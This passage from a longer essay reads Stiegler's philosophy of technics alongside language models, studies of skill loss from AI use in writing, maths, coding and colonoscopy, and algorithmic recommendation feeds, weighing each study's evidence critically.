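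In these respects a model is more like a language than an archive. In *Too Soon / Too Late*, a memorial lecture for Stiegler, Ross (2023) describes a language as nothing more than all the speech acts of its speakers and their shared belief that it exists. It changes without anyone intending it to. A child who learns English picks up the habits of millions of earlier speakers without learning who first said what, and a model's weights hold something similar, fixed at the date when training stopped. Stiegler already had a term for such shared deposits, collective secondary retentions, and thought that they need objects to carry them. A model is an unusual carrier because it stores the habits of a language more reliably than it stores particular texts.

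The chatbot's sentence about an invented grandmother is harder to fit into Stiegler's account. A flint preserves traces of its maker's gestures and the blog describes a real kitchen, but the generated sentence records nobody's experience. That alone isn't new, since a census average of 1.9 children doesn't describe any actual family. But a chatbot, unlike a census table, can sound like someone recalling her childhood. Once a user posts the sentence online, it becomes an ordinary tertiary retention for everyone who reads it, and it may also end up in the training data of later models.

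*Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* (2024) argues that text-generating AI automates only the placing of language in external objects and leaves interpretation to readers. It relies on a 2019 passage in which Stiegler says that tertiary retentions, however automated, open up possibilities but can't choose between them, because choosing means breaking with automatism. This is true of a book, but a chatbot that summarises a contract has already selected what the reader will see, whether or not that counts as choosing.

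### Does a model have retentions of its own?

Husserl's scheme fits a language model only loosely. The text so far would be primary retention, the weights secondary retention, and the probabilities for the next token protention. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that tokens come in order, as events do, and that their number roughly tracks how long a conversation takes. But a week's silence between two messages adds no tokens, so it leaves no trace unless the software inserts the date. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) asks what time would be like for such a system if it were conscious at all. It contrasts two images from the psychologist William James, a saddle from which one looks both backwards and forwards, and a glow-worm's spark that lights only the point it covers.

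Stiegler's successors disagree, and Ross sets out several positions. The philosopher Catherine Malabou, who used to think only brains were plastic, now finds a creative dimension in machine learning. Yuk Hui thinks ChatGPT does more than match patterns, because learning machines use feedback to improve how they decide. Alombert and the mathematician Giuseppe Longo answer that a chatbot gives two different replies to the same request only because its designers built in a random element.

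Ross sides with Alombert and Longo. A listener hears the same record differently the second time because the first hearing changed her and because she brings her own memories and desires to the music. When a model answers the same request differently, its weights have not changed, and the difference comes from chance. Ross therefore sees no relation between what AI does and Stiegler's circuit of retentions.

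His contrast holds for two separate conversations but less well within a single one. If a user repeats a question in the same conversation, the model calculates its second reply from text that includes the first exchange, so the reply may differ even without any randomness. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) calls language models "stateless generators" because each call starts afresh, and describes how developers have since given agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, a memory outside the model. The agent's software saves records of past work and retrieves a selection when they are relevant to a new decision. The review judges such a memory by how well it serves the decision at hand, not by how much it stores.

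The agent thus has tertiary retentions of its own. It also acts on them, for example by changing a program or placing an order. Such action is consistent with Stiegler's concept, because the Jacquard loom also performed the pattern stored on its cards. Selection fits the concept less well. In his account of the melody, a living person's memories select what to keep from the material the object supplies, but in an agent, software does some of the selecting. Ross could still reply that an agent wants nothing, so nothing in its records can matter to it, an objection that better memory software wouldn't answer.

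### Two attempts to extend the idea

*Totalitarian Technics* (Brosnahan, 2025) starts with AI scribes, which record and summarize medical consultations. Brosnahan argues that Stiegler explained how memory and skill pass into objects but not how attention does. He proposes the word "epidianoesis" for the passing of a narrow, analytical kind of attention into machines and institutions. He relies on the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist's account of this kind of attention, which links it to the left half of the brain.

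Brosnahan is unfair to Stiegler here, since attention is the A on the left of the Nanjing formula, but his example is a good one. A doctor who writes her own notes has to decide what mattered in the consultation, but if she signs a summary, she starts from a selection she didn't make. Stiegler's vocabulary can describe this without a new word or a theory of brain halves. Brosnahan's analysis is conceptual, and finding out whether doctors who use scribes notice less about their patients would require observation.

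In *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, a preprint from the company 8T5 Innovations, Hua (2026) argues that the grammatisation of speech, the work of turning its continuous flow into written form, is passing from people to computers after five thousand years in which a human mind had to do it. He bases this on what he calls "synthetic literacy", in which people talk loosely to a machine and get back a finished report. Kings and merchants have always dictated to scribes, so for most speakers the delegation is old, but the scribe was a person who had learned to write and could teach others. Hua's point is sound if it is limited to the replacement of that person by a machine. It also gives a clear sense in which a language model differs from a phonograph, which stored speech but never composed any.

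### The quarrel with Derrida's readers

All of this assumes that we can learn something about experience itself from the history of devices, which some of Derrida's readers deny. According to a summary on the website of the AA School, an architecture school in London, Geoffrey Bennington, one of Derrida's translators, thinks that Stiegler misread what Derrida meant by "originary technicity". The summary also says that, in Bennington's view, Stiegler's sense of emergency about technology pushed him into "a refined form of positivism", meaning that he treated a philosophical question as one about facts.

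Derrida held that nothing is simply present. Even to hear a note as part of a tune, a listener has to relate it to notes that are no longer there. He called this relation to the absent a trace and described it with words taken from writing, but he meant it to hold for living things in general, with or without tools. On that view, no invention could have created the trace or could abolish it. Bennington objected that Stiegler turns this general condition into a series of dated gadgets, such as the phonograph (1877) and the cinema (1895). He also objected that if the trace becomes technical only with human beings, Stiegler must imagine an earlier life without technics, which is the kind of pure origin that Derrida questioned throughout his career.

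Stiegler replied that he did mean something different. His term "tertiary retention" refers to what Derrida called the supplement, an outside addition that turns out to have been needed all along, but treats it as something with a history. He complained that Derrida's theory doesn't distinguish primary, secondary and tertiary retention, and so can't explain how a change in the third affects the other two. He also didn't deny that there were traces before tools. According to Ross, he wrote in 1995 of a supplementarity that comes "before any particular support". But *Technology and Media the Press of Sensations* (Stiegler, 2025), published after his death in the journal Parrhesia, treats technics and writing as synonyms, and it is easy to see why Derrideans felt that he had substituted one for the other.

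His defenders add that the objection forces a choice he refused to make. In *Stiegler Reading Derrida*, Roberts explains that for Stiegler the human originates neither in biology nor in a transcendental consciousness, one that makes all experience possible.

*Of a mythical philosophical anthropology* accepts Stiegler's claim against Heidegger that people can relate to time only through technics. The claim is too strong if it covers every experience of time. A baby can follow a few notes of a lullaby before it knows what a recording is, so recordings can't be what makes hearing a tune possible. Bennington is right on this point. Stiegler can give up that broad claim and still hold that scripts, records and software change which notes people pick out and which past they take for their own. His thesis then becomes an ordinary claim about history and psychology, which evidence could refute. A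 Derridean may call that positivism, but Derrida's trace is at work in both a clay tablet and a chatbot, so it can't help anyone find out whether the chatbot affects people in ways the tablet did not.

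## How knowledge passes into machines, and whether AI users lose skill

Storing knowledge in a book or a language model doesn't by itself make anyone know less. Stiegler thought the damage began when people relied on the stored knowledge and stopped learning it themselves. He used the word "proletarianisation" for the loss that occurs when a person's knowledge passes into a machine and the person doesn't relearn it. He took the word from Karl Marx, but complained that Marxists used "proletariat" as another name for the working class. In Stiegler's sense, a well-paid engineer is a proletarian if she can only follow her software's instructions.

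### From Marx's factory to Greenspan's models

Marx compared the craftsman with the factory worker. A craftsman guides his tool, which takes years to learn. In a factory, the machine makes the movements because its builders have designed the craftsman's skill into it, and the worker feeds it, watches it and clears jams. In his notebooks of 1857–58, now known as the *Grundrisse*, Marx wrote that the machine had itself become the virtuoso. The skill still exists in the machine and among the engineers who design it, but the worker doesn't have it. His employer can replace him within days, and boys who would once have learned the craft from him no longer do.

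Stiegler extended this beyond the factory in *For a New Critique of Political Economy*, a short book written in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and in later works. He distinguished three kinds of knowledge that people can lose. *Savoir-faire* is knowing how to make or do something, and workers lost it to industrial machines in the nineteenth century. *Savoir-vivre* is knowing how to live, including how to cook, bring up children and entertain guests. Stiegler thought consumers lost much of it in the twentieth century because marketing and broadcasting supplied ready-made ways of doing these things. Theoretical knowledge is the ability to explain why a result holds and to question the assumptions behind it. He thought scientists, managers and officials were now losing it to computers.

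Şan (2022), in *Bernard Stiegler’in Teknoloji Felsefesi Problemleri*, discusses Stiegler together with Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German philosopher who also borrowed from Marx. Anders wrote that people now stand before technology as the proletariat stood before the ruling class, and have to keep up with it as a factory worker keeps up with a machine. He thought this stage of industry was final. Stiegler's account is more hopeful because it describes what people lose as knowledge, which they can learn again.

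Stiegler's example of lost theoretical knowledge is Alan Greenspan, who ran the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1987 to 2006. In October 2008, a few weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Greenspan admitted to a committee of the House of Representatives that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works. He had trusted banks to protect their own shareholders. He also said the risk models had failed because their data mostly covered the previous two decades, a time of euphoria. Stiegler took this as the confession of a proletarian. In his view, the most powerful economist in the world had let automated systems do the economic reasoning and no longer understood what they were doing.

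Greenspan is an odd example of a proletarian. He had a theory that self-interest would keep banks prudent, and he kept to it for years while critics told him it was wrong. He was stubborn, but that doesn't show he had lost the ability to theorise. The description better fits bankers who bought mortgage securities because a model rated them safe, and who couldn't have checked the rating. Their case also shows why this kind of loss is hard to notice. As long as the models worked, bankers who didn't understand them could make the same trades as those who did.

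### When relying on a machine becomes a loss

In Stiegler's account, people have always placed memory and skill in objects, so doing that can't by itself be proletarianisation. Alombert's *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »* (2025) states the further condition that the individual puts knowledge into a machine "sans possibilité de le ré-intérioriser" (with no possibility of taking it back in).

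Taken literally, this condition is very strict. An accountant who has used a calculator for thirty years could relearn long division in a weekend, and a student whose chatbot writes her essays could still learn to write. Usually they do not because they lack the time or a reason to. Similarly, nothing in the machine prevented Marx's factory worker from learning the old craft, but few people would have paid him for it. The weaker condition, that people do not in fact relearn the knowledge, is the one that matters in practice, and it is easier to test.

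Alombert argues that the machine tool took over know-how, and that the algorithmic machine is now taking over knowing how to write and speak. Borrowing from Marx, she calls this a proletarianisation of expression, and she fears that chatbot users will lose the ability to express themselves. She sees a similar danger in companion chatbots such as Replika. People who get used to immediate, tailored answers may become impatient and unable to understand someone who sees things differently, which would be a loss of *savoir-vivre*. She finds a precedent in Immanuel Kant, who in 1784 mocked people who relied on a book for their understanding and a doctor for their diet, and who saw no need to think as long as they could pay. Alombert compares them to people who pay for a ChatGPT subscription.

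The comparison with Marx is a loose one. Factory machines took over movements that craftsmen had made by hand, whereas a language model's ability to write comes from the texts of millions of strangers. The people whose knowledge went into the model are therefore mostly not the people who may lose theirs by using it. If users do lose skill, the likely cause is that they practise less. Researchers can study this directly by having people do a task with AI, then taking the AI away and comparing their unaided work with that of similar people who never had it. If the AI users do worse, they have learned less. To show that they have lost a skill, researchers would also need an unaided score from before they used AI. To show proletarianisation in Stiegler's sense, researchers would have to test them again months later to see whether the skill had returned.

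*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why good evidence is scarce. Company data on AI use cover huge numbers of people, but they mostly show people applying skills they already have, not whether beginners are acquiring any. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. According to the paper's review, experiments repeatedly find that AI improves people's performance while they use it, but their unaided ability afterwards stays flat or falls. The review also finds that the outcome depends heavily on how people interact with the AI. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

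### Essay writers and "brain atrophy"

In the best-known experiment, described in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab divided 54 people into three groups. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine, and one with no tools. According to The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*, the participants were mostly students at five universities in the Boston area, and they had 20 minutes for each essay, on prompts from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each participant wrote three essays over four months, using the same method each time. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT.

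While they wrote, electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers then estimated connectivity, meaning how strongly the signal in one place influenced the signal in another. It was strongest in the people who wrote unaided, weaker in those with a search engine and weakest in those with ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just handed in, and none of them quoted it correctly. By the third session, 6 of the 18 still couldn't quote correctly. In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, alpha and beta, whereas the people who got ChatGPT only after three unaided essays remembered their texts better. Kosmyna and colleagues use the term "cognitive debt" to mean that users save effort now but think less well later.

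People remember sentences they have composed better than sentences they have pasted. This explains the striking quotation result without assuming that anyone's memory has declined.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, found more serious problems. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. That figure assumes a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, which is a demanding standard, but 18 people per group is very few by any standard. Some of the preprint's comparisons by essay topic use only two to four essays per group. A "significant connection" in the preprint is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer of them doesn't necessarily mean a group's brains were less active. In the beta band, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the unaided group. The preprint also contradicts itself about the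 fourth session, reporting in its results section that the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than the other group and in its discussion that they quoted less accurately.

Stanković and colleagues also point out that people with a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools. This matters for Stiegler's theory because a search engine is also memory outside the body, yet relying on it did no visible harm here. Its users still had to write their own sentences and choose what to read.

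The fourth session comes closest to testing for lasting harm, but it can't establish it. The ChatGPT users had never written an unaided essay for the researchers before, so there was no baseline from which to measure a decline. They were also compared with people who had already practised unaided writing three times. Their weaker connectivity could mean that using ChatGPT had harmed them, or only that they were newer to the task. Stanković and colleagues add that the writers got prompts they had seen before, and that no group used its original tool on a familiar prompt for comparison.

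A simpler experiment supports part of the preprint's account. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned students to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users scored lower on a questionnaire about mental effort, attention, deep processing and strategic thinking. This is good evidence that they were less engaged while writing, but people will report less effort when a tool does part of the work, and we can't learn much from one session about whether they lose skill.

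Alombert goes much further, citing the MIT study as showing that ChatGPT causes "atrophie cérébrale" (brain atrophy). She adds that the regions for creative ideas and for connecting meanings are no longer activated, and that returning to normal brain activity becomes very difficult once users lose their chatbot. Her footnote cites a summary in the magazine Le Grand Continent, not the preprint. Atrophy is the wasting of tissue, which EEG can't detect because it measures voltages on the scalp. Detecting atrophy would take repeated MRI scans of the same people. The preprint reports weaker connectivity, which doesn't mean that regions were inactive, and it had no measure of what was normal for the ChatGPT users when they wrote unaided.

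The researchers object to such language. In Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, they answer "No!" when asked whether language models make people dumber, and ask journalists to avoid "brain rot", "harm" and "brain damage". But they invited some of it with a title about accumulating debt. They also state on their project website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, that the ChatGPT group performed worse than the unaided group "at all levels". On the same page, they warn that the study had not passed peer review as of June 2025 and that it covered a small local sample, one kind of task and one chatbot.

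Alombert's argument doesn't depend on the claim about the brain. Earlier in her article, she explains Stiegler's view that memory devices can always cause an atrophy of the life of the mind. This view concerns what people can still think and say, so the evidence for it would come from essays, conversations and exams.

### Learning less with help at hand

The strongest evidence that AI can harm learning comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the set-up. In each session, pupils reviewed course material by solving practice problems with their notes and textbook, then sat an exam without any help. Some pupils also had AI for the practice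 problems. One group got GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. Another got GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints prepared by teachers instead of answers.

Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had never had AI. The GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as the pupils without AI. PsyPost's article on the trial, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, explains that pupils with GPT Base often copied its answers without understanding them, even when the answers were wrong. They also misjudged how much they had learned. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that pupils tend to use such tools as "an answer machine".

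This experiment is much better than the MIT one because it was large and randomised and tested the skill itself. But pupils took the exam soon after practising, so the 17% measures how much less they learned from a practice session. It doesn't show that they became worse at mathematics than before, or that they were still behind at the end of the year. GPT-4 is also an old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils would copy fewer wrong answers, but they would get no more practice.

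Adults with professional experience show a similar pattern. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

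The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin report 17%. By their statistical test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The quiz gap was largest for debugging, which means finding out why code fails. During the tasks, people without AI ran into a median of three errors and had to work out what each one meant, while AI users had a median of one.

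Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code over and over | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
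| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The first and fourth rows are the most interesting because both groups let the AI write the code, but two of the participants then asked about it. That looks just like learning the knowledge back, but two people are far too few to support a conclusion, and the participants chose their own way of working. The curious ones might have done well on any quiz. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to ask follow-up questions.

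The programmers' weakness in debugging matters even if they always have AI, because somebody has to notice when its code is wrong. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, makes the same point in its summary of the trial. Bankers who couldn't check a risk model had the same trouble in 2008. One can still object that all these experiments take away a tool people will have in real life, and that nobody thinks less of an engineer who can't do long division. This objection is stronger for tasks where a wrong answer is obvious, or where the machine is so reliable that checking wastes time.

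The study is limited because the whole session took about an hour and the participants had no need to use Trio in their jobs afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, which can carry out a programming task with less human participation. That seems likely, but they didn't test it. The failed pilots also provide some evidence about people's habits. In the first, 35% of the people in the group without AI used AI anyway, and in the next, about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings.

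*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (August 2026) reports a similar study with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles alone, then in a phase where they might be able to ask for help, then alone again. The help was simulated and did not come from a real chatbot. People asked for it more often when asking had less of a downside, and those who asked did worse in the last phase. Weaker solvers probably ask for help more, though the researchers could use the first phase to compare people of similar ability. The result points the same way as the two trials, but it is weaker evidence than either because people chose whether to ask.

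### Losing a skill already learned

Everyone in the trials described so far was learning or reviewing something. Doctors who have done a procedure thousands of times are a harder case for the view that AI merely reduces practice for beginners. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. They compared examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

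If AI caused the fall, these doctors lost part of an existing skill within months. They may have got used to waiting for the highlight and searched the screen less carefully when there was none. But nobody had randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for those months. The patients seen later may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Researchers should repeat the study elsewhere with a comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. They should also follow the doctors after the AI is switched off. If detection recovers within a few weeks, the doctors had picked up a bad habit, which is far too minor to call "proletarianisation".

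There is less evidence of lost skill in office work. Shen and Tamkin mention one study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away. Its researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". The consultants learned little, but they lost no skill because they hadn't been data scientists to begin with. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), knowledge workers who used generative AI often reported less mental effort and described moving from "doing" to "overseeing". That is close to Marx's account of the factory hand, but it is the workers' own impression, and overseeing well may require a great deal of knowledge.

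The largest study is reported only second-hand, in *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI. The study analyzed 3.2 million interactions with adaptive tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kind of problem that AI can do for them, and they did persistently worse on later, supervised questions that tested retention. If this holds up, it is the best evidence so far that the harm outlasts a single session, and it comes from ordinary studying. However, such records can't show who used ChatGPT. The ten years also include the pandemic school closures, which would matter less if they affected all kinds of problem equally.

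*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a partly contrary result from competitive programming. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for a signature of AI use in their practice records. Users with a stronger signature generally improved more slowly, except among those who had made the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school pupils. Among people who entered in the AI era and reached the ICPC, those whose practice shifted further towards the signature tended to do better when AI was not allowed.

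The elite contests ban AI, so they select people who have learned to program. Anyone who let AI do the practising probably never qualified. This selection effect is the explanation proposed in the paper itself, and it means the result isn't evidence that AI is harmless to talented people. The result does show that two people can use AI heavily, produce the same programs with it, and end up with very different skill. Stiegler's account leads us to expect this, but so does the ordinary view that people learn from practice.

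Most of this evidence is about people learning less on a task. The Polish doctors are the only clear candidates for having lost a skill they already had, and the tutoring records are the only evidence of lasting harm. None of these studies gave people time and reason to relearn the skill and then tested them again, so none tested the condition that makes a loss proletarianisation.

### What a safer tutor implies for the pharmakon

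GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model, and pupils used both for the purpose their teachers intended. The 17% drop is therefore evidence against the view that tools are neutral, which implies that such honest use should not have harmed the pupils. The better result with GPT Tutor supports Stiegler's claim that people can change the conditions under which a technique does harm. The trial is also close to the three-group test imagined earlier, except that most of the guidance came from the software.

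But Stiegler also held that every technique takes something from its users, and the trial gives less support for this. The GPT Tutor pupils lost nothing that the exam could measure. A follower of Stiegler might answer that they lost the habit of starting a problem without a hint. This is quite plausible, and a researcher could test it by giving them an unfamiliar problem to solve on their own. Until someone does, the claim that GPT Tutor must have harmed them in some way is only a guess. The safeguards removed most of what Stiegler would call the poison, but they produced little remedy, since GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and yet the pupils did no better on the exam.

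The trial also bears on Stiegler's refusal to classify techniques by what they are in themselves. Pupils at the same school, reviewing the same course, did worse with one chat window than with the other, so the difference was in the software. Stiegler could fairly reply that GPT Tutor worked because teachers had written its hints, and so had put a school's care into the software. In that case, exteriorisation helped the pupils, because a teacher's knowledge of where they get stuck had passed into the machine.

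Outside a trial, however, a pupil can close the tutor and open a chatbot that just gives the answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* mentions an earlier experiment whose participants preferred automated help because it was easier, even though it did less for their thinking. In the logic puzzle study, people asked for more help when they had to give up less to get it. The designer of a tutor that makes pupils work can't control whether they use a chatbot instead when homework is due the next day. Parents have some influence over that choice, and so do teachers, who could base part of the mark on work done in class without AI and tell pupils so before they start the homework.

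## How algorithms act before people decide

Much of what people see online reaches them without their choosing it, because software has predicted what will hold their attention and put it on the screen. A pupil who has a chatbot do the homework, by contrast, has decided to use it. Stiegler thought this automatic selection harmed people by affecting what they come to want, which is a different harm from losing a skill. He took his description of the process from two Belgian scholars, the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns, who called it "algorithmic governmentality".

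### Collect, correlate, act

"Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's word for governing people by shaping how they conduct themselves. Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, describe a form of it that uses large stores of data to "model, anticipate and pre-emptively affect possible behaviours". They divide it into three steps, which merge in practice.

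In the first step, companies and governments collect data by default, often before anyone knows what it will be used for. Most of it records trivial acts, such as a purchase, a journey or a web search. People give it up readily because a single item reveals little. It also looks objective, since nobody produced it to make an impression.

Next, software searches the data for correlations. Data mining produces hypotheses from the data, whereas a traditional statistician starts with a hypothesis and tests it. For example, the software might find that people who shop online after midnight miss more loan payments, and a lender can use this without knowing why.

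In the last step, software uses the correlations to match a person to a profile, and a company sets a price or picks an advert to suit it. Rouvroy and Berns imagine a traveller who finds a flight from Brussels to Pisa for €180, looks elsewhere for a cheaper one, and returns half an hour later to find the fare at €230. The airline's website has classed her as a "captive traveller" who needs the ticket. If she switched to another computer, she would see €180 again. But the higher price works as an alarm, and she buys before she has thought about whether the trip is worth it. Rouvroy and Berns don't name the airline or give any data, and fares also rise because cheap seats sell out.

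Rouvroy contrasted law with a newer approach, which she calls pre-emption, in a debate with Stiegler at the Centre Pompidou in October 2014, later published as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016). A law makes public what is forbidden, and people can still break it and then argue in court about what it means. Pre-emption changes people's surroundings so that an unwanted act can't happen or never comes to mind. She imagines a life insurer that searches online forums for victims of domestic violence and refuses to cover them. The insurer would treat such a woman as "almost already dead" because of what people with her profile tend to suffer, and she might never learn why she was refused.

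Rouvroy and Berns are more careful than this example may suggest. They deny that people are reducible to their data, and they grant that automated surroundings could spare people trivial choices and free their minds for better things. In *The Ghost in the Legal Machine*, Harkens (2018) argues against Rouvroy that the creative side of law makes it possible to criticise such systems. This seems right, because a customer who is refused insurance can demand reasons if the law entitles her to them, and a legislature can create that entitlement. It is harder to see what she could contest if an advert for the policy never reached her.

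### One evening on a video feed

A feed of short videos goes through the three steps every few seconds. Suppose a man opens an app at eleven at night to check one message, and a 20-second clip of two drivers arguing starts to play. He watches 18 seconds. The app logs the clip, how long he watched, the hour, and that he didn't press "like".

To choose the next clip, the software takes several hundred candidates. For each one, a model estimates how likely he is to finish it and how likely he is to share it, using his own log and the logs of people who have behaved like him. The software combines the two estimates into a score, for example:

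score = P(finish) + 10 × P(share)

For a clip about baking bread, the model estimates 0.30 and 0.01, giving a score of 0.40. For another quarrel, it estimates 0.50 and 0.03, giving a score of 0.80. The app plays the quarrel, he watches it to the end, and the app logs that too. After an update, the model might estimate a 0.55 chance that he will finish a quarrel. The app never showed him the baking clip, so the log contains nothing about whether he would have liked it.

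These numbers are invented, but code that Twitter published in 2023 ranked posts by a weighted sum of this kind, in which a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted "like".

The man's log records choices from a menu that the software put together. In *Aux miroirs de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026), a published conversation, Alombert contrasts this kind of prediction with a weather forecast. A forecast doesn't cause the storm, but people often help make autocomplete's prediction come true by accepting the word it offers. Likewise, the man watches more quarrels partly because the software predicted that he would. Designers know about this problem and can reduce it by including some clips that the model has little information about.

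A feed can also adjust to very little evidence. In an earlier article, Alombert describes a 2022 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers opened TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old girls and paused for a few seconds on videos about body image and mental health. About two minutes later, TikTok was recommending videos related to suicide. We can't infer what most girls see from a few invented users, but the test does show that a pause is enough to change what TikTok recommends next.

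### Prediction ahead of expectation

Stiegler used this analysis in *Automatic Society* (published in French in 2015). He connected it with his account of memory, in which people's expectations (protentions) grow out of their own memories. A feed calculates the next item from the stored behaviour of millions of people and shows it before the viewer has formed their own expectation.

Alombert explains that Stiegler called this "neuropower", an alliance between automatic processes in software and automatic responses in the brain. He thought it triggered reflexes and drives at the expense of desire. For him, a desire is always for something singular that can't be compared with anything else, and it takes time and attention to form. He disagreed with the anthropologist René Girard, who thought people want things because others want them. A recommender that offers a clip because similar users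 liked it fits Girard's theory quite well, but Stiegler would have said that it doesn't produce desire. Rouvroy and Berns similarly write that the aim is to make people act "without forming or formulating a desire".

Stiegler put great weight on speed. Şan quotes his calculation that digital signals travel at 200,000 kilometres a second, four million times faster than nerve signals. This is a poor comparison, because people don't watch a feed at the speed its signals travel. The relevant difference is that the app starts the next clip in a fraction of a second, while a tired viewer may take several minutes to ask himself whether he wants to go on. Stiegler's conclusion still holds, because the app acts before the viewer decides.

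It is less clear how new this is. Television also started the next programme before viewers had decided to watch it, and Stiegler had complained about that for years. But a broadcaster showed every viewer of a channel the same programme, and couldn't change the schedule because one of them seemed interested.

### Understanding without reason

Stiegler's deeper objection borrows a distinction from Kant. The understanding brings what we perceive under concepts, as when somebody recognises a clip as a street fight. Reason judges what is worth doing, for example whether a child should see the fight at bedtime. In the debate with Rouvroy, Stiegler argues that the understanding works analytically, so people can turn it into calculation, and that Kant would have accepted this if someone had shown him how. Reason makes decisions, which he thought nobody could calculate. He summed up the result of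 automating the understanding as "We gained in understanding but we lost in reasoning". Software now sorts clips and viewers far more finely than any human editor could, but no one asks whether watching another quarrel at midnight is good for a particular viewer.

The formula simplifies Kant, as Stiegler admitted. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, the understanding combines what the senses provide as well as analysing it. The formula also wrongly implies that the process no longer involves judgement about ends. In the video example, somebody at the company decided that a share was worth ten completed viewings, which is a judgement about what the feed is for. The viewer took no part in that decision and doesn't know about it. The people who set the weights now exercise reason in the viewer's place, so the complaint becomes a political one about who decides.

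Stiegler's main opponent on this point was Chris Anderson, then the editor of the technology magazine *Wired*. In his 2008 article "The End of Theory", Anderson claimed that scientists with enough data could do without models and hypotheses, because correlations would be sufficient. His best example, as Şan recounts, was Google's translation software, which used statistics without analysing the grammar of any language. Şan also reports the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's reply that Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn had shown long ago that science needs hypotheses.

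Stiegler had a different objection, that Anderson had abolished the difference between fact and law, between how things are and how people want them to be. In his words, "the law is a promise", one that people make to each other knowing that they will sometimes break it. Rouvroy had given an example of this in courts that use software to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. A judge who follows the estimate is safe, but one who releases a prisoner against its advice will be held personally responsible if the prisoner commits another crime. An estimate about people who resemble the prisoner therefore tends to become the decision about him, although no law requires this.

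Stiegler mixed this objection with a weaker one. He treated Greenspan's admission that the risk models had failed as a refutation of Anderson, but it shows only that a correlation can fail when circumstances change, and more data might have helped. The point about fact and law would hold even if the predictions were perfect. A court could know for certain that one prisoner in five will reoffend and would still have to decide whether that is too many. Anderson was largely right about translation, where good results don't depend on a theory of grammar, but people can't learn which books deserve translation from translated text, however much of it they have.

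Stiegler also differed from Rouvroy, who had looked for things that resist digitisation, such as pity and unrealised hopes. He replied that anything can be digitised, and that the important question is whether it can be reduced to calculation. He therefore asked for machines that leave people room to interpret and to interrupt the automatic process, rather than for an end to automation.

### From attention to attachment

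Alombert extends this argument to chatbots, which she sees as similar to feeds in many ways. A feed predicts which video a person will watch, and a chatbot predicts which words will answer a request. Both come from private companies that profit from keeping their users, and both can reinforce opinions people already have. She describes the change from feeds to chatbots as a move from an economy of attention to an "économie de l'attachement" (economy of attachment), in which companies profit from the bond between a user and a product.

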